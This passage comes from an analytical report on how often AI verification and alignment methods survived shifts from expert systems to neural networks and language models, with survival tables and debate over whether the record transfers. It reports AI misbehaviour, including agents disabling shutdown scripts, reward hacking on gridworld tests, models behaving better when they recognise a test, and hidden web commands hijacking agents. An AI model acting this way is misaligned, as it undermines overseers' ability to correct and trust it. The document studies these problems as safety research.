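The answer also depends on what counts as survival. A strict rule counts only intact techniques, while a loose rule also counts adapted ones.

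| Rule | Learned networks | Language models | Both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 35% (17–59%) | 24% (10–47%) | 24% (10–47%) |
| Loose | 59% (36–78%) | 59% (36–78%) | 47% (26–69%) |

Switching from the strict rule to the loose one raises the survival rate by 24 percentage points at the first shift and 35 at the second. Two people may therefore agree about every technique even if one says that a quarter survived the shift to language models and the other says that well over half did.

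Ten techniques survived each shift in some form, but they were not the same ten. Program proof and Lyapunov proofs dropped out at the second shift, while rule-base checking and model checking came back. All six techniques that survived the first shift intact also survived the second in some form, compared with two of the four that had been adapted at the first.

Several ratings could reasonably have been different. If neuron coverage and simulated delay margins counted as adaptations, the loose share at the first shift would rise to 12 of 17, or 71%. At the second shift, a stricter view of prompt checking would lower the loose share to 53%, and a more generous view of written reasoning would raise it to 65%. Rating hazard analysis as adapted would reduce the strict share for language models to 18%. Minimum-competency requirements and plan validation were rated intact at the first shift mainly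 because of how the checks work. If a technique needed a record of use to count, the strict share at that shift would fall from 35% to 24%.

### Eight rule-base checkers from 1997

Lists from the time offer a partial check on the hindsight in the list of seventeen. Tsai and colleagues tabulated eight programs for checking rule bases in 1997. (One of the three authors, Zhang, had helped build PREPARE.)

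| Program | Largest rule base tested | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| CLINT | Not given | Researchers grouped it with programs that revise faulty theories |
| COVADIS | 200 rules | Its author went on to a related method from database theory |
| COVER | 550 rules | Others enhanced it as VERITE; it also grew into COVERAGE |
| IN-DEPTH | 334 rules | No known successor |
| KRUST | 200 rules | Its developers turned it into a toolkit, KrustWorks |
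| MELODIA | 10,562 rules | Unknown |
| PREPARE | 500 rules | Unknown |
| SACCO | Not given | Researchers used it in the Savoie experiment |

COVER and KRUST have the clearest descendants. *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using COVERAGE* extends COVER to systems in which several knowledge-based programs work together. In *Representing Problem-Solving for Knowledge Refinement*, Craw and Boswell (1999) describe KrustWorks as a source of components for building repair tools for different kinds of expert system.

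CLINT was only partly a checker. In *Towards Friendly Concept-Learners*, De Raedt and Bruynooghe presented it as a program that learned concepts by generating examples and interacting with its user. Esposito later listed it among systems that revise theories written in logic. In a 2011 thesis, Paes wrote that such systems were still not widely used, mainly because they were inefficient.

Marie-Christine Rousset, who wrote COVADIS, kept working on the same problem with a different method. *Verification of Knowledge Bases Based on Containment Checking* (Levy and Rousset, 1998) used a question from database theory, which asks whether everything that satisfies one description must also satisfy another. Database researchers took up Levy and Rousset's work on this question, and *Conjunctive Query Containment and Answering under Description Logics Constraints* cites it. An idea can therefore outlast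 a program by moving into another field, where people are unlikely to count it as a survivor of expert systems.

These verification tools had few users even in their own time. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet tested one of them, SACCO, on a program that monitored satellite batteries. They reported that none of these tools was widely used, partly because developers had little evidence that they worked.

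Practical circumstances also affected which tools survived. According to Preece, Lockheed stopped developing EVA largely because its Prolog software was hard to move to other computers. Boeing used KB-Reducer to check seven of its systems, but AT&T, where the program originated, never used it in regular operation. Neither outcome is strong evidence about whether comparing rules is a good method.

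None of the eight programs is known to be in use today, though the evidence is thin for most of them and missing for MELODIA and PREPARE. If all eight are out of use, the survival rate for tools is 0%, with an interval of 0% to 32%. But the method most of them shared is still used on decision tables and access policies, and an adapted form is used on instructions to language models.

The choice of unit could therefore change the main result. If the list of seventeen contained these eight programs instead of the single entry for rule-base checking, it would have 24 entries. Under the loose rule, 9 of those (38%) would have survived the shift to language models, compared with 59% of the original list.

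Even a list of methods can hide failures if it groups several methods into one entry. Tsai and colleagues describe twelve approaches to checking a knowledge base. One represents rules as a Petri net, a diagram for modelling concurrent processes, and another multiplies matrices to find anomalies. The list of seventeen puts nearly all of these approaches under one heading, so the whole entry counts as surviving if even one approach in it survived.

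### Five general methods from 2004

Menzies and Pecheur chose their methods on a different principle. They argued that AI software is still software, so engineers should start with the methods they already use on complex programs. The evidence in the earlier sections supports these ratings for their five methods:

| Method | Learned networks | Language models | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Intact | Intact | Developers run models on tasks with known answers |
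| Run-time monitoring | Intact | Intact | Programs check an agent's actions against rules |
| Static analysis | Adapted | Confined | Verifiers bound the outputs of small networks |
| Model checking | Confined | Adapted | Programs search models of agents' plans |
| Theorem proving | Confined | Confined | Programs such as Lean check proofs that models write |

Three of the five methods, or 60%, survived each shift under the loose rule, almost the same share as for the seventeen. This is only slight confirmation, because the interval for three out of five runs from 23% to 88% and the last three methods overlap with entries on the longer list. Menzies and Pecheur also chose methods already established in ordinary software, which had a better chance of lasting than a new technique for expert systems.

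Testing and monitoring, the two methods that stayed intact, support the weakest conclusions. They covered only the runs that took place, so engineers lost less when the system became harder to understand.

Some of the tools in the 2004 survey have also lasted. MathWorks still sells PolySpace, the program that colours code green, red or orange. It analyses code written in C, a language programmers still use.

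### Biases in the count

Lists from the time also favour successes. Preece and colleagues reviewed five checkers in 1992, choosing the most frequently cited early ones and including their own. Preece's later review covered only tools that industry had used or that had influenced other work. Preece noted in 2001 that reliable information about errors was hard to find, partly because knowledge engineers did not want to advertise failures.

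Even a few forgotten failures would noticeably lower the share of techniques that survived. Adding four techniques that survived neither shift would lower the loose share at each shift from 10 of 17 (59%) to 10 of 21 (48%). Adding seventeen would lower it to 10 of 34 (29%).

A fairer sample is possible. *A survey of tools for the validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (1997) identified tools from a decade of literature and sent questionnaires to their builders. Preece also mentions a project in which the company SAIC assessed whether 134 validation techniques from conventional software would work on knowledge-based systems. Someone could trace all 134 without first judging which were worth remembering. With that many techniques, a survival share near 59% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, rather than about 21.

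Neglect biases the count in the other direction, because a technique nobody has tried can get the same rating as one that failed. For example, rule-base checking looked obsolete until developers began writing long instructions for language models.

A technique's name can also stay in use after its content has changed. Counting by name would include neuron coverage as a survivor and raise the loose share at the first shift to 65%. The ratings avoid that mistake, but "adapted" still covers very different degrees of survival. The loose rule counts exhaustively searching an agent's plan the same as asking a language model whether two instructions conflict.

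Wilson's formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but many of the techniques rely on the same things:

- Readable rules: rule-base anomaly checking and rule-trace explanation.
- Program code or a finite model of it: structural coverage, model checking and program proof.
- Equations for a machine: Lyapunov proofs, reachability and barrier certificates, gain and phase margins, and backup controllers.
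- Probabilities for named events: sensitivity analysis and evidence-conflict measures.
- A checkable description of acceptable output: minimum-competency requirements and plan validation.
- Answers that someone can judge: blind comparison and proper scoring rules.
- An account of how a system could cause harm: hazard analysis and safety cases.

In five of these seven groups, either every technique survived the shift to learned networks in some form or none did. If each group counts as one case, the sample size is seven, and the interval around 59% widens from 36–78% to 26–85%. Techniques in the same group don't always have the same outcome, so the right interval probably lies between these two. Even the narrower interval is too wide to tell whether a technique will probably survive.

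### Four possible causes

Splitting the table by a possible cause makes the groups even smaller, but a large enough difference may still show. The figures below use the loose rule.

| Question | Answer | Survived learned networks | Survived language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the technique examine the system's internals? | No | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| | Yes | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Does it need a formal specification? | No | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
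| | Yes | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Do regulators or industry standards require it? | No | 8 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| | Yes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Was it mainly for expert systems, which have largely gone out of use? | No | 8 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| | Yes | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Only the first split clearly separates the ratings. All seven techniques that can treat the system as a closed box survived both shifts: minimum-competency requirements, blind comparison, plan validation, backup controllers, proper scoring rules, hazard analysis and safety cases. Under the strict rule, six of the seven survived the first shift and four survived the second, while none of the other ten techniques survived either.

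There are 19,448 ways to choose ten survivors from seventeen techniques, and only 120 include all seven of these. If survival had nothing to do with internals, the chance of all seven surviving would be about 0.6%. That figure overstates the evidence, because the techniques aren't independent and the same judgement produced both the ratings and the split. The definition of "intact" also makes part of the result unavoidable, since nobody can apply the same procedure to rules that no longer exist.

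Program proof, Lyapunov proofs and reachability analysis are exceptions that help explain the pattern. All three examine internals, yet engineers adapted them to learned networks. They require internals that a program can process, such as a network's weights. Sensitivity analysis, evidence-conflict measures and rule traces, which require internals that a person can interpret, survived neither shift.

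Three techniques that examine a system's internals have survived the shift to language models, mostly because engineers now apply them to something outside the model. Rule checkers examine the model's instructions, model checkers examine its written plans, and reachability methods examine how its actions could affect files or bookings.

Six of the seven techniques that need a formal specification survived the first shift, even though nobody can write one for honesty or helpfulness. The seven are minimum-competency requirements, model checking, plan validation, program proof, Lyapunov proofs, reachability and barrier certificates, and backup controllers. By the same calculation as before, chance would produce an advantage at least as large as the one observed about 8% of the time at the first shift and 35% at the second. The strict rule removes most of the advantage at the first shift and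 reverses it at the second. The sample is too small to tell whether needing a formal specification helps or hurts a technique's survival.

The same is true of official requirements. Structural coverage and stability margins, which aviation rules or common engineering practice call for, remained confined, while hazard analysis and safety cases, which several industries require, survived. A regulator can keep a technique in use on conventional software without making it work on a neural network. The group has only four techniques, so changing one rating would shift its survival rate by 25 points.

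Continued use of the older systems also doesn't distinguish the survivors from the rest. The four techniques designed mainly for expert systems (minimum-competency requirements, blind comparison, rule-base checking and rule traces) did about as well as the others. But continued use probably explains why no technique was lost. Every confined technique still has systems it can be applied to, since engineers still write conventional code, tune linear controllers, build Bayesian networks and maintain access policies.

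## Alignment methods that moved from game-playing agents to language models

Engineers designed the seventeen older techniques for systems that people wrote by hand or described with equations, so the techniques only distantly resemble today's methods for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The more recent shift from game-playing agents to language models is a closer comparison. Between about 2016 and 2020, much alignment work assumed that advanced AI would come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a game or simulation and gradually learns to earn more of a numerical reward. When language models became the dominant approach, researchers found out which of their methods they could still use.

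### Two lists of problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight problems into small games on a grid. Four of the eight were already in the earlier paper, so the two papers cover nine problems in total.

In most of the games, the agent receives a reward while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they want, and the two can differ. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the numbers for one game, in which the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. A box blocks the direct route. The agent can reach the goal in five steps, earning 45 points, by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. Pushing the box aside takes seven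 steps and earns 43. The hidden score deducts 10 points for the stuck box, which leaves the direct route with 35, less than the detour's 43.

Researchers still study all nine problems, but in different forms:

| Problem | Example from 2016 or 2017 | Form in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A robot knocks over a vase to save time | A coding agent deletes files it had no need to touch |
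| Reward hacking | A robot covers a mess so that it can't see it | A model gets a high score from a flawed test without doing the task |
| Scalable oversight | Nobody can check every item a robot throws away | Nobody can check every long or expert answer |
| Safe exploration | A robot tries putting a wet mop in a socket | An agent does damage on a real computer during training |
| Distributional shift | A robot trained in an office works in a factory | A model meets tasks unlike its training data |
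| Interruptibility | An agent disables its off switch | An agent interferes with a shutdown command |
| Absent supervisor | An agent takes a harmful shortcut when unobserved | A model behaves better when it recognises a test |
| Self-modification | An agent drinks whisky that makes its moves random | An agent edits its own instructions |
| Adversaries | An enemy may have hidden the agent's prize | A web page contains hidden commands for the agent |

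Some of the new forms are close to the originals. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* also presents five of the gridworld problems as workplace tasks, such as moving a database. Safe exploration has changed the most. A robot can hurt someone while it is learning, but a language model's bad answers during training normally harm nobody. The problem returns when developers train agents that can run commands, and developers mostly deal with it by isolating the computers the agents use.

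### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Nobody has a simple formula for a good backflip, but most people recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this fact to train agents without a written reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and learns to earn more of the reward that a second neural network, the reward model, predicts.
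2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model gives the clips total scores R₁ and R₂, which imply a probability that the person will choose the first:

P(clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and a clip that leads by two has an 88% chance. Chess ratings predict winners in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

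After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. People also had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of what makes a good Pong player, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, repeating the same rally endlessly.

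Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to the language model GPT-2. The robot had started with random movements, but GPT-2 could already write, and training on the reward alone could have made its text incoherent. They therefore subtracted a penalty:

reward = r − β × log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training writes it, and ρ is the probability that the original model would. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which is about 4.6β for a text that training has made 100 times more likely. The penalty also keeps the model's writing close to the kind of text that the reward model can score accurately.

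With 5,000 comparisons, GPT-2 learned to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The people making the comparisons liked the copying, perhaps because they treated it as a quick sign of accuracy, but it was not what the researchers meant by a good summary.

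Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by working more closely with the labellers they hired. They gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and kept checking the answers. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training instead of continuously. In 61% of cases, people preferred the new model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the poster had written. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

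*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any kind of written request. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year.

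The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers depend heavily on it, and the reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) still use the comparison formula from 2017. But RLHF has become a smaller part of training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces a move since 2024 towards rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), RLHF is the last of eight training stages because a model can exploit a reward based on preferences more easily than one based on correct answers, and a late stage gives it less time to do so.

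People now do less of the judging too. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human judgements. Many new teams use feedback from AI models because good human data is hard to get, according to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes methods in which a model scores each answer against written criteria, such as completeness and safety.

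Reward learning counts as adapted. The formula is the same, but using it on text required a model that could already write and a penalty to keep that model close to its starting point. It also gives weaker assurance on text, because a person comparing two long answers may miss a false statement in the one they prefer, whereas a two-second clip shows nearly everything the robot did.

### Nine other methods

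Most of the other methods were research ideas rather than established tools, so "use" here includes use in research.

**Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning**, proposed in 2016, treats a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot must learn this from the person's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues noted that their own method could count as a special case in which the person only states preferences. The full game is much harder to solve. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley used it to train an assistant that helps people construct buildings in the video game Minecraft and must infer what they want. The method is still confined to simulated worlds.

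**Safely interruptible agents** address a problem that simple arithmetic can show. In the gridworld version, an agent that walks straight to its goal earns 42 points, but half the time an interruption freezes it on the way and leaves it with −100. Its average is −29. If it first takes a detour to a button that disables the interruption, it earns 38 every time. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that certain learning algorithms are indifferent to interruptions in which a person overrides the agent's actions. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that developers mostly use on language models, lack this property unless someone modifies them. The problem is still current, since Palisade Research found in 2025 that some language models disabled a shutdown script in order to finish a task. But no developer is known to use the 2016 solution, so it counts as lost. (Someone could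 argue for "confined", because the result still holds for the older algorithms.)

**Penalties on side effects** were meant to discourage every kind of unnecessary damage at once. The simplest penalty measures how far the world has moved from its starting state, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent would then try to stop other people from changing anything. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. A spinning fan, for instance, could count as changing constantly or not at all. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had trained its coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for not undoing them. This training targets only one kind of damage, which the developers had already noticed. The general penalty has no known use on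 language models, and it is also rated "lost".

**Constrained reinforcement learning** trains an agent to maximise a reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. Researchers developed it partly to reduce accidents while robots learn. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it could limit a language model's harmful answers, and in 2025 Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues trained small language models this way, using one learned score for helpfulness and another for harm. In this adapted form, the method limits harm in what the finished model writes, and that harm is itself an estimate.

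**Debate**, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018, has two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. The hope is that the person can identify the better argument even on a question too hard to answer alone. In an early test, the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59% when the pixels were random and 89% when the debaters chose them. Researchers now run debates between language models, and in 2025 a team at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on debate. The procedure is the same as in 2018, and its promise is still mostly theoretical.

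**Iterated amplification**, also from 2018, breaks a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model answer them, and trains the model to give the combined answer directly. A person guides the process, so in principle nobody has to judge anything too difficult. The first experiments used small algorithmic puzzles. In late 2025, Alex Zhang and colleagues at MIT had language models split up very long texts and call copies of themselves on the parts. Rating the method "adapted" on this basis is generous, because they were trying to improve answers rather than safety and no person oversaw each step.

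**Adversarial training** began with image classifiers. Researchers altered images slightly to fool a network, then trained it on the altered images. The method has been adapted for language models, where the attacks are text written by people or other models. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that looks for hidden commands that can hijack its web-browsing agent, and said it trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. Unlike a proof of robustness, adversarial training protects only against attacks similar to those someone has found.

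**Feature visualisation** also started with image networks. A program begins with random noise and changes it gradually until a chosen neuron responds strongly, which may produce a picture of dog faces or wheels. Text consists of separate words, so a program can't change it as gradually. In work published in 2025, Anthropic's researchers instead interpreted parts of a language model by collecting existing passages that activate each part most. The aim is still to find what a part responds to, but searching for passages replaces generating an image, the step that gave the method its name, so this is a borderline case of "adapted".

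**Gridworld test suites** are being used again, in text form, to test language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models gridworld games as maps made of letters and symbols, without stating the goal. In the absent-supervisor game, all four took the harmful shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of visible reward but only 13 on the hidden score. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

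These results are harder to interpret than those from 2017. One model did well on the interruption game only because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. Another scored −9 on a boat-racing game, and telling it to complete laps raised its score to 22. Çağatan and Zhao stress that the model that misread the interruption square scored 48 on the boat-racing game without being told to complete laps, but the other model's 31-point improvement suggests that missing instructions caused a good part of its failure. A low score on the adapted tests may now mean that a model misread the map or the task.

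### Problems last longer than methods

All nine problems are still current. Seven of the ten methods survived in some form, but only debate survived intact. The Wilson interval for seven out of ten is 40% to 89%, so the survival rate is not clearly higher than the 59% of older techniques that survived the shift to language models. Stricter ratings for iterated amplification and feature visualisation would lower the count to five out of ten.

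The problems were more likely to survive than the methods because their descriptions don't depend on how anyone builds AI. For example, an employee, a robot and a language model can all behave differently when the supervisor leaves. Methods depend on details such as the learning algorithm or a way to measure change in the world. The two methods that didn't survive addressed problems that have become more pressing, so a problem's survival is poor evidence that early work on solving it was useful.

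The choice of problems also reflected the technology of the time. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, scalable oversight and reward learning, which they considered important but hard to turn into gridworlds. All three became major topics in language model research. Developers went on to use reward learning the most of the three, and a researcher in 2017 who worked only on problems that fit the standard test environments would have missed it.

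This sample probably overstates how much transfers from one kind of AI to another. The change took only a few years, and language models are still neural networks that developers train partly by reinforcement learning. Irving and Christiano intended debate and amplification for questions in ordinary language from the start. Many of the same people did the work before and after the change. Christiano, for example, co-wrote the 2016 problem list and all four papers that took reward learning from simulated robots to InstructGPT. Fewer methods would probably survive a change that replaced neural networks or brought in researchers who didn't know the earlier work.

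## Arguments over whether the record applies to alignment

In 2018, when many alignment researchers still worked on game-playing agents, the AI researcher Jon Gauthier left an AI safety workshop with doubts about much of the field. Researchers often assumed that solutions for the next generation of AI would also help with far more powerful systems later. Gauthier argued that these solutions might depend too heavily on the technology of their time to work on later systems.

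### Manure and collisions

Over a hundred thousand horses worked in New York in the 1890s, and their manure threatened public health. An engineer could have spent a career clearing it away. Cars then removed the problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which nobody in the age of horses could have prepared for.

Gauthier argued that a problem may vanish, as horse manure did when cars replaced horses. He suggested that the difficulty of specifying rewards for complicated tasks might vanish from AI in the same way, since it matters only if developers train systems to earn rewards. He also argued that a problem may remain while its solutions become useless. Cars run people over, as runaway horses did, but stop lights and airbags look nothing like the measures that protected people from horses.

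The evidence so far is mostly against the claim that alignment problems will vanish when the kind of AI changes. All nine alignment problems described in 2016 and 2017 are still current, and developers still struggle to specify rewards. Some problems did disappear with expert systems, such as the trouble Rushby and Crow had with the order in which CLIPS tried its rules, but that problem came from one tool. Most alignment problems arise because people can't state exactly what they want or can't check everything a system does, and both difficulties would probably remain with a new kind of AI.

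The claim about solutions has much better support, since seven of the seventeen older techniques never moved to neural networks. "Fatally" is still too strong, because more than half did move in some form. Cars also replaced horses almost completely, whereas engineers still surround every neural network with conventional software that needs the old checks.

Several readers of Gauthier's draft thought that safety research might transfer. He agreed about its most philosophical parts but doubted that technical work would. He was too pessimistic about technical work, because blind comparison and proper scoring rules are technical methods and both survived intact. Other reviewers suggested that safety research might itself cause the next shift, for example if making AI resist attacks required a new way to build it. Gauthier agreed that this could happen but thought such research was simply better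 machine learning.

### Principles that outlast their proofs

In early 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth responded to the same worry by advising researchers to look for principles simple and general enough to survive a change in the theory around them. His example is a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, which states that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a quantity that never changes. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws are the same at all times. Noether's proof covered only classical physics and did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle survived and helped physicists find the new theory by ruling out candidates that broke it.

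Wentworth doesn't try to jump straight to the next way of building AI, because without such principles there are too many possibilities to search. He also didn't think researchers could ignore the next shift, which he expected within five years. Nearly five years later, the leading systems are still language models, though developers now train them to reason at length and act as agents. Whether that counts as a new paradigm depends on the definition.

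Lyapunov's work fits the advice well. His idea of a quantity that always decreases dates from 1892, and engineers now use it on neural controllers. Evidence-conflict measures are a less encouraging case. The principle behind them lasted, but nobody passed it on, and neural network researchers seem to have reinvented it, so the earlier work saved them no effort.

Wentworth's example of work that failed to last was Chris Olah's research on the insides of image networks. He thought Olah's team had to start again almost from nothing when it turned to language models. A reader disagreed, pointing out that the team had made quick progress and had kept the idea of circuits, groups of connected neurons that together carry out a recognisable step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each of them some support. Circuit analysis began with image networks, but researchers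 designed many of today's tools for parts that only transformers have.

A reader later questioned Wentworth's assumption that a research field has one hard central problem. The reader argued that medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess mostly advance through many small improvements that people can combine, and that alignment might do the same, at least until AI systems can replace human researchers. Wentworth answered that fields like these have already solved their central problem. He thinks that when current methods can't solve a problem, progress on its smaller parts probably won't carry over to the methods that do solve it.

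Neural network verification offers evidence for both positions. Many small improvements have made verifiers far faster since Reluplex, but none of them brought anyone closer to a formal specification of honesty. A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion had noticed something similar in developing surgical robots, where the hard part is usually working out the requirements, and even the best design will be wrong if they are wrong.

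The reader also argued that developers could keep building AI from neural networks, even if another design performed better, so that existing safety tools would still work. Wentworth thought this very unlikely. It's more plausible where a regulator can require an older technology, as Europe's aviation agency plans to do at first for the most critical aircraft software.

### Repeating the research on a different kind of AI

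Another researcher, who was planning to work on language models, asked whether that work would still help if the first AI able to take over worked differently. It might learn by updating a store of memories, or get most of its abilities from a symbolic program. The researcher concluded that a surprising amount would transfer directly. Behavioural tests work on any system able to take them. Experiments that train a language model in an environment where it can cheat, then check whether it misbehaves elsewhere, can be rerun on any AI that researchers know how to train. Work on written reasoning would transfer worst, because a new system might not write any.

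The older record supports this ranking. All seven techniques that treat the system as a closed box survived both shifts, while rule traces, the older technique most similar to written reasoning, survived neither. But the researcher acknowledges that a test can survive a shift even though its results no longer mean the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about another system. This has already happened with the gridworld games, where a language model's low score may only mean that it misread the map.

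Some direct evidence exists on methods that look inside a model. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took three experiments that had been done on transformers and repeated them on Mamba and RWKV. These are recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier word.

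- Steering adds a list of numbers to a model's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. It worked on the recurrent models, but often less strongly.
- The tuned lens translates the activity in a middle layer into a guess at the next word. The guesses improved from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.
- Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Researchers had trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts without Bob could still pick out the correct answers when he was there.

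Paulo and colleagues expected the tuned lens to transfer because it relies on each layer adding a small correction to a running total, and the recurrent models are built this way too. A method's prospects therefore depend on which of its assumptions a new design keeps, and some designs keep fewer. Barez and colleagues note that many studies judge a model by the next word it predicts, which doesn't work directly on diffusion language models because they fill in several words at once. Even among transformers, the common design of sending each input to a few of many small "expert" networks causes trouble, because changing one layer's activity may change which experts later layers use.

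Different designs might also learn the same concepts, which would help any method that looks for them. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, split the internal activity of a small Mamba model and a small transformer into thousands of features. They scored each pair of features, one from each model, by how often both were active out of all the times that either was. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features had a strong match, meaning a score above 0.35. They chose that cutoff after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and they had no scores for random pairs to compare with. The result is therefore weak evidence for shared concepts.

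### Whether the older techniques are a fair comparison

The seventeen techniques come from systems that did one job and had no internal representation of the people testing them. A language model can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, which may cause a method to fail even after it has carried over to a new model.

Failures of the older systems also rarely caused large-scale catastrophes. The Nimrod fire and the X-15 crash killed people, but investigators could study both and engineers could change their methods. Adapted techniques often matured over years of such corrections. If a single failure of a very powerful AI could be irreversible, an alignment method would have to work before engineers had a failure to learn from. Both differences make the older record too optimistic a guide to alignment.

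Research on adversarial examples is a closer match in one respect, because its opponent adapts. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a network that correctly labels a photograph of a cat but, after a change too small to see, is 99% confident that it shows guacamole. About 9,000 papers in ten years made little progress on this problem. One defence, published at a leading security conference, produced a network that classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. When the paper's own attack altered a sample of the images, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. Carlini suspected that the attack was pushing in the wrong direction, reversed it by changing one character of code, and cut accuracy to 5%.

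Carlini concedes that that problem may have been unusually hard, because the researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the network. But they knew what counted as success, because an image has a correct label. Nobody can write a mathematical function that equals 1 exactly when a model explains how to build a bomb. Carlini could test an image defence in two days, but he thought nobody knew how to do that for a language model.

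Rushby found the same lack of specifications in 1988. The other main obstacles have also recurred. The number of cases to check grew exponentially for rule bases and again for neural networks, and people can't interpret the weights of image networks or language models. These obstacles have little to do with whether a system is narrow or general, which is a good reason to keep the older techniques in the comparison.

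Biologists made a similar bet on simple cases in the 1940s, when some of them studied viruses that infect bacteria, although colleagues doubted that anything so simple could explain larger organisms. Much of what they learned about genes also held for people, and they could check this because they already knew a great deal about people. An alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent life reproduces by splitting in two. Alignment researchers are closer to the alien, because they can't yet examine the systems that worry them most.

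The older record is therefore a reasonable guide to how often methods outlive the technology they were made for, but a poor guide to whether the surviving methods will be good enough.

### If AI systems do the research

In all these cases, people did the rebuilding. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AI systems could do more alignment research in a few months than the whole field has done so far. Their first task might be to build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, which is much like the task human researchers face now. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects the plan of building an expert AI researcher and leaving alignment to it. Wentworth objects that such a system may produce work that looks good to its users but fails after the next shift, and that people can't recognise this unless they understand the problem themselves.

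AI can already make it easy to rebuild a technique. For example, a coding agent wrote the verifier Vibecheck. But the same ability could bring new kinds of AI sooner. Suppose 59% of techniques survive each shift, as in the older record, and surviving one shift doesn't make a technique more likely to survive the next. After three shifts, about 21% would remain (0.59³). For 59% to last through all three, about 84% would have to survive each one. The real losses might be smaller, since eight of the ten techniques that survived the first shift also survived the second.

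Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily someone can check the result. An AI can rebuild a verifier and test it on thousands of questions with known answers, but it can't test a method for detecting dishonesty this way when the system is unlike any before it. Developers can usually tell more quickly whether a new design is more capable, so methods without a clear test are likely to fall behind.

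### A worked estimate for steering

To estimate the probability that people will still use steering, intact or adapted, after the next shift, we need a number for each step. Some of these numbers are guesses.

1. **Choose a starting rate.** Steering acts on a model's internals. Of the ten older techniques that examine internals, three survived each shift. This gives 30%, or odds of 3 to 7.
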